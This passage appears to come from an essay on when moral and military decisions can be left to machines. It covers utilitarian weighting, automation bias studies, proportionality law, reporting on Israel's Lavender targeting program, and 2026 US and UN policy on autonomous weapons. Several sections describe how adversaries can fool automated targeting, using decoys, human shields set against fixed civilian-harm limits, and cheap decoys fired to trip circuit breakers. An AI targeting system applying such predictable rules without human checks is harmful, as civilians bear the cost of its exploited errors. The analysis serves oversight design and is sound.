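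So far every preference has counted, whatever the reason for it. Harsanyi rejected this in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, so it can't require anyone to help a person hurt someone else out of spite. A spiteful person is still a member of the moral community, and their other interests still count.

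This can change the decision. Suppose the armed group gets 50 units from a northern route, and 20 of them are pleasure at the thought of its enemies in the south going hungry. Without those 20 units, the northern route is worth 140 in total and the southern route 145, so the convoy should go south.

J. J. C. Smart defended the opposite view in 1973. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others are suffering and enjoys the thought. Smart held that this universe is better than one whose only inhabitant has the same belief and is miserable about it. On this view, pleasure is good in itself, and cruelty is bad because of the harm it usually does. Such a utilitarian would count the armed group's 20 units, but would also count the hunger in the south and any future cruelty that rewarding the group might encourage.

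Another objection is that Harsanyi's own theorem requires respecting unanimous preferences. If all the parties preferred the same plan, some of them out of malice, a sum corrected to exclude malice could reject it. Harsanyi could answer that the theorem applies to the corrected preferences. But then the observer has to decide which preferences are decent before adding them up, and the theorem can't justify that decision.

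Ronald Dworkin instead argued in 1977 for excluding every preference about what other people get, including kind ones, because such preferences let some people count twice. If these preferences counted, a village that many residents sympathise with would get more food than an equally hungry village that nobody thinks about.

Harsanyi's exclusion also misses aggressive aims that involve no malice. A government may want a neighbour's province for its ports without feeling malice towards anyone. That aim stays in the sum, and the observer has to rely on the losses of the people the government would conquer to outweigh it, or on rights and legal duties to civilians that no sum can override.

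This is difficult in practice because motives are hidden. The armed group may want soldiers in the south to go hungry because it hates them or because they shell its villages. Both motives would lead to the same request, and a group that knows malice doesn't count will say that it is afraid. If there is a 50% chance that the 20 units come from malice, the observer would subtract 10 on average, and north would win by 150 to 145.

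Observers also tend to see malice in their enemies, as the experts who overlooked the humanitarian aims of ISIL's followers may have done. If observers can discard any preference that looks hostile, they can easily discard an enemy's legitimate interests too. It seems right to leave out cruel preferences when there is good evidence of them, such as orders to starve a town after its garrison has left. Without such evidence, it is safer to count the interest and weigh the harm to others against it.

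### Declining to rank

All these methods give each option a single number, which puts the options in a complete ranking. Eckersley argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use such a ranking, because strong moral convictions can contradict each other. Suppose plan X seems better than plan Y because it saves more lives, Y seems better than Z because it helps the worst-off, and Z seems better than X because it keeps a promise. Any complete ranking of the three violates at least one of these judgements.

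Eckersley's examples come from population ethics. We start with a small population of very happy people. We make them slightly happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living, which hardly seems worse. We then make everyone equal, at a level just above that of the people we added, which seems better still. The result is a huge population with lives barely worth living, and most people would say it is worse than the one we started with. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other aims, such as well-being, freedom and fairness.

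He proposes two ways for a machine to represent such conflicts. The first is a partial ordering, which lets the machine leave some pairs of options unranked. To avoid the contradiction among X, Y and Z, it has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. If it left only one open and still ranked X above Y and Y above Z, it would follow that X ranks above Z, which settles the third comparison.

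The second is an uncertain ordering, which gives a probability that one option is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a probability of 1/3 or more of being violated. For a circle of n judgements, the figure is 1/n.

Eckersley suggests that the problem of comparing different people's preferences, and the need to keep people honest, may not apply to AI systems. Both apply in the convoy example, but a partial ordering helps with the comparison problem, as Sen showed in 1970. Suppose we are unsure how much the government's units should count relative to everyone else's. North is better by a total of 35 units for the other two parties and worse by 20 for the government, so it wins as long as the government's weight is below 1.75. If every reasonable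 weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the machine can recommend north without knowing the exact weight. If the reasonable weights go up to 2, it has to decline to make a recommendation.

Uncertain orderings are easier to act on but can mislead, because they leave out the size of the possible gains and losses. Eckersley mentions a rule under which the machine takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the government exaggerated. North is then three times as likely as south to be the better choice. But the machine would lose 5 units on average by choosing north, because the possible loss is 65 and the possible gain is only 15. A machine for allocating aid should therefore track the size of each possible mistake as well as its probability.

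When a machine declines to rank two options, someone still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a better option, but says "none of these options are ideal." If the convoy waits, both districts stay hungry, and cancelling it would produce a total of only 75. A person who takes over the decision has no better way than the machine to weigh one party's interests against another's, but can be held to account for the weights they choose.

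Parties can also exploit a machine that declines to rank options when it is too uncertain. A government that expects to lose the decision, and would rather see the convoy delayed than sent north, only has to create enough doubt to prevent a ranking. The agency can reduce this incentive by announcing in advance what will happen if the machine declines, for instance that the trucks will leave by Friday and divide their load equally.

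## Deciding what may be left to a machine

This work consists of four tasks: gathering evidence about a party, estimating its utilities, setting the weights, and acting on the result. People can leave some of these tasks to a machine and do the others themselves. A deceiver can exploit each task in a different way.

| Task | What delegation gains | What a deceiver can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Searches more images and messages than any staff could | Decoys, forgeries, and hiding the signs the machine looks for |
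| Estimating utilities | Compares many explanations and updates them daily | Conduct that fits the wrong type |
| Setting weights | Treats similar cases alike | Exaggerated need, or civilians placed where the rule forbids an attack |
| Acting | Responds within seconds | A provoked attack on a false target, or preparations kept just below the threshold |

### An enemy who learns the rule

Suppose an army is looking for an armed group's command posts in a town of 1,050 buildings, 50 of which are posts. A program flags any building that has a new antenna and visitors at night. It flags 40 of the posts and 10 of the other 1,000 buildings, so 80% of the flagged buildings are posts.

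Then the group learns the rule, hides the signs at 20 of the 40 posts, and fakes them at 30 ordinary buildings. The program now flags 60 buildings, and only 20 of them are posts. It still reports 80%, because that figure dates from before the group adapted.

Human analysts fall for decoys too, but they don't all look for the same things. Every copy of a program has the same weakness, and an enemy who obtains one can test disguises on it in private. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this problem algorithmic monoculture in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that armies with similar systems lose the variety of viewpoints they need to notice deception.

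The army can change the signs at irregular intervals and send people to check a random sample of flagged buildings. If they find posts in only 4 of 12 buildings, the army should stop trusting the 80% figure, because a result that low would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples if it were still right.

Gathering evidence is the easiest task to delegate, provided that people keep checking it, for example by visiting a building. Estimating the parties' utilities is riskier because people can't check an estimate this way, so a machine should report the rival explanations it considered along with its estimate. A machine can consistently apply weights to the parties' interests, but it can't derive those weights from evidence, so people should set them openly. Whether the machine may also act depends on what happens if it is wrong.

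### The case for delegation

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It also doesn't feel panic or a desire for revenge.

Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property when it wasn't necessary. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

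He also points out that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would.

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

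Arkin's evidence shows that soldiers often fall short of the law, but not that a machine would do better. A machine that never panics still has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. His argument is strongest where the target is easy to recognise and there are few civilians, as when a missile approaches a ship at sea. It is much weaker where the enemy dresses as civilians, because a machine can consistently misidentify people without ever panicking.

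### How often people defer to a machine

Many proposals have a person approve what the machine recommends. This protects people only if the approver is able and willing to disagree.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All of the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

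*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other.

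Random advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so nobody should have changed their mind because of it. If someone is right 70% of the time and reverses 60% of the answers the robot disputes, they will be right on only 46% of those answers.

How much people rely on a machine's advice depends partly on their experience with AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or a machine. People with very little experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

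The participants in these studies were students and members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Trained officers may take more care, or may have less time to do so. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people accept between 60% and 80% of automated recommendations in high-stakes settings, even when these are demonstrably wrong. That range comes from other research and is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the errors were to spot.

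*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Adding a human reviewer to a good machine can therefore make the results worse, so accuracy alone can't justify having one.

A human reviewer catches fewer of a machine's errors when they defer to it. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who examined each one independently would catch 80 of the errors. If the reviewer accepts 60% of the recommendations without looking, they catch only 32 and miss 68. Deception makes this worse, because a decoy good enough to fool the machine may also fool a reviewer who sees the same information.

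### Who answers for a mistake

According to Devitt (2022), we can fairly blame someone for harm to civilians only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene, and were free to choose. An officer who has seconds to approve a recommendation and can't find out what it is based on may meet none of these conditions.

The officer is still most likely to take the blame. Devitt calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The people who designed the system, bought it and set its thresholds may escape attention.

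Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates accidents from civilian deaths that an army's rules and procedures regularly produce. This distinction matters more when a machine applies the rules. If a general approves a threshold and a program applies it 1,000 times, the general has made the most important decision in all 1,000 cases.

An army can make this responsibility clearer by recording who set each threshold, what evidence the reviewer saw, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat similarly propose that commanders keep written accounts of their reasoning. A record can't settle who was morally at fault, but it makes it harder to blame the last person who pressed a button.

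### What proportionality asks a commander to compare

The law of armed conflict already has a rule, called proportionality, for weighing military gains against harm to civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts proportionality as binding.

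The comparison comes after other duties. A commander may not aim at civilians, whatever the advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to them. Suppose a strike on an ammunition depot would be equally useful by day or by night, but would probably kill ten civilians by day and two by night. The commander has to choose the night, and doesn't need to decide how many lives the depot is worth to do so.

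The commander still has to decide whether two deaths would be excessive. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available, not how the attack turned out. The answer depends partly on the enemy's estimated aims, because destroying the shells brings little advantage if the group never meant to fire them.

There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the military value of destroying a depot depends on the rest of the campaign. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues gave the same scenarios to military and academic experts and found that their judgements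 varied widely.

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". That wording may help judges deal with extreme cases, but it gives a programmer no number to enter. A machine can estimate how many people are in a building, but any limit it uses on the number of deaths is one that somebody chose.

### Why civilians' opinions don't count

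Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Their opinions do not affect it. Even if a list experiment found that 90% of a village supported an armed group, a death there would count as much as a death in a village that hated the group.

This limits how an observer may use estimates of a population's utility function. They can help an agency judge whether residents would rather have food or electricity, but an army can't use them to discount residents' lives. It also can't treat a village's hatred of the armed group as permission for a strike, because the residents who want the group gone can't accept the risk on behalf of their neighbours.

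The rule also has a practical justification. If support for the enemy reduced a village's protection, attackers would have a motive to find support everywhere, and the evidence for it would often be poor.

The rule can be exploited, however. If a machine never recommends a strike expected to kill more than five civilians, a group that learns this can protect a rocket launcher by keeping six civilians beside it. Using people as shields is illegal, but under the protocol, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. Ignoring the six civilians would remove the group's incentive to put them there, but it would also mean killing people who had no choice about being there. A fixed, predictable limit makes this tactic easier, which is a reason to judge each case separately.

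### Civilian-harm limits in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's report on a program of that name that Israel used in the war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said that the army knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that reviewers still often spent only about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was a man.

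They also said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are both right, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Abraham doesn't claim the army attacked everyone on the list.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers assess proportionality separately for each strike.

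In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. In earlier wars, the limit had usually been much lower. The report drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack but said that it had followed the law.

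The two investigations give similar figures for the limit, which makes the figures more credible, though the investigations may have shared some sources. The evidence about how Lavender worked is weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous officers whom the army contradicts. If the reports are right, officers set the weight and the software let them apply it far more often. A limit based on a target's rank doesn't meet the legal test by itself, because the advantage of killing a junior fighter varies from day to day.

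An enemy could also exploit such a list. Abraham quotes a book in which the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit suggests that frequent changes of phone or address could help to identify militants. A fighter who read it could keep the same phone, while families who had fled their homes would go on changing phones and addresses. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes Lavender and a related program called The Gospel, which help people choose targets, from weapons that attack on their own. Rules written only for autonomous weapons may therefore not apply to these programs.

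### Matching a machine to a trusted person

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched In the Moment, a programme for decisions on which experts disagree. It started with battlefield triage, where a medic has to choose whom to treat first. Since there is often no agreed right answer, the researchers measure how a particular human decision-maker tends to choose and try to build a machine that chooses the same way. The programme counts as a success if experts would be willing to hand decisions over to that machine.

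For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, attitude to risk, and whether a casualty's own misconduct should count against them. They instructed several language models to decide like a person who was high or low in one attribute, and the models' choices moved in the intended direction. The results improved further when the researchers asked each question several times and gave some answers more weight than others.

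This shows that a program can be steered towards a stated set of priorities in written exercises. The models were small by the standards of 2026, so we can learn little about current systems from their error rates. A more lasting limitation is that matching a medic's priorities doesn't justify them. If two medics disagree about whether to treat an enemy fighter before a lightly wounded comrade, an army settles the dispute simply by choosing which medic the program will copy.

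Triage is easier than most problems an observer faces, because casualties can rarely fake a serious injury such as a severed artery. In a negotiation, however, a machine that perfectly copied a wise negotiator's priorities would still give bad advice if a government had deceived it about the government's aims.

### US policy at the end of 2026

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't mean a person has to approve each attack.

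On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Anyone who relies on the directive now has to check which version is in force. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgement.

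People also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that they can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include the whole chain of software from finding a target to attacking it, which would deal with the gap that Lavender reveals.

Military doctrine has moved towards more delegation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting guidance approved in April 2026. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas now a person starts the action. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions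 and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

The department is also reorganising its forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the human-judgement standard into law and require systems that leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In mid-November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that the full Senate hadn't taken up the bill and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. The bill expires if Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027.

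### The United Nations talks

International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on elements for a possible agreement but did not decide whether it should be binding.

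In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly supported negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

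The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a weaker result. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference decides by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal. According to a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting, Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States didn't support binding rules either.

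An aid agency or an army can't wait for these talks to settle which decisions to delegate, but it can adopt its own tests for when a machine must hand a decision back to people.

### Does the choice change if the party is deceiving us?

Suppose a commander will approve a strike only if a building is at least 60% likely to be a command post. The program reports 80%, but if the group has learned the program's rule, the true figure is 33%. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that the group has learned it, so the average is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 71%. That is above 60%, so a machine that used only the average would recommend the strike.

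The test is instead whether the choice would change under a plausible deception, and here it would. The decision therefore goes back to a person, who can look for evidence that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the antenna is connected to anything.

A deception has to be specific to count as plausible, since a general suspicion fits any evidence. The agency should also set a minimum probability in advance, perhaps 10%. Otherwise, an enemy could stop every decision by spreading rumours of a trick.

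### Can the harm be undone?

People can correct some of a machine's mistakes, such as sending trucks down the wrong road, but they can't undo a strike on the wrong building. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which AI advice makes leaders overconfident that they could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. If they acted on that belief, no later correction could make up for the mistake. Calabria's argument is about the future, and he offers no data for it.

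Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, so the agency has to compare that with the harm of a wrong strike. Suppose a program is right about 90% of the buildings it recommends striking. Waiting an hour for a second source would expose half of its errors, but if the building is a real post, there is a 20% chance that the group leaves in that time. If a missed post does 10 units of harm, waiting does 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 units on average and lowers the chance of a wrong strike from 10% to 5%. Waiting is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 36 units of harm, 3.6 times as much as a missed post. Most people would put the harm of killing a family by mistake well above that.

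The answer is different for a rocket that will land in 15 seconds. No person can review the evidence in time, and an interceptor fired at a false alarm usually does little harm. People have to make the decision beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the machine may fire. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) recommends that commanders set confidence thresholds and automatic circuit breakers before the fighting starts. A circuit breaker might stop the system after three interceptions in a minute until a person restarts it. But an enemy who knew this could fire three cheap decoys first. Commanders therefore have to set the limit by comparing the harm that could result if the machine kept firing with the harm that could result if it stopped.

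### Are the weights in dispute?

As with the convoy, the machine can recommend an option that ranks first under every reasonable set of weights. If there is no such option, it should report which options rank first under which weights and leave the choice to people.

Suppose the night strike on the depot is expected to kill two civilians. One experienced officer would accept no more than one death for that advantage, and another would accept five. Better estimates of the number of people nearby won't resolve their disagreement. Someone with authority has to choose, give reasons, and answer for the choice. If the expected number of deaths were ten, both officers would refuse, and the machine could safely rule the strike out.

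A machine should not be left to act just because people agree on how to weigh the interests involved. If the evidence for a strike might be planted, or if there is time to check it, a person should decide, even when every officer would approve the strike on that evidence.

### Making the review real

Handing a decision back to a human reviewer achieves little if the reviewer simply approves what the machine recommended. The agency can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It can also give them sources that the machine didn't use, so that one decoy is less likely to fool both the reviewers and the machine.

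The agency can also measure how much reviewers defer to the machine by mixing in exercises that contain deliberate errors and stopping each one before it leads to any action. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their approval is a meaningful check. If they catch only 15, the agency should give them more time and fewer cases, or admit that the machine is making the decisions. Some of the planted errors should imitate what a deceptive party would do, because reviewers who are good at spotting a blurred photograph may still miss a well-built decoy.
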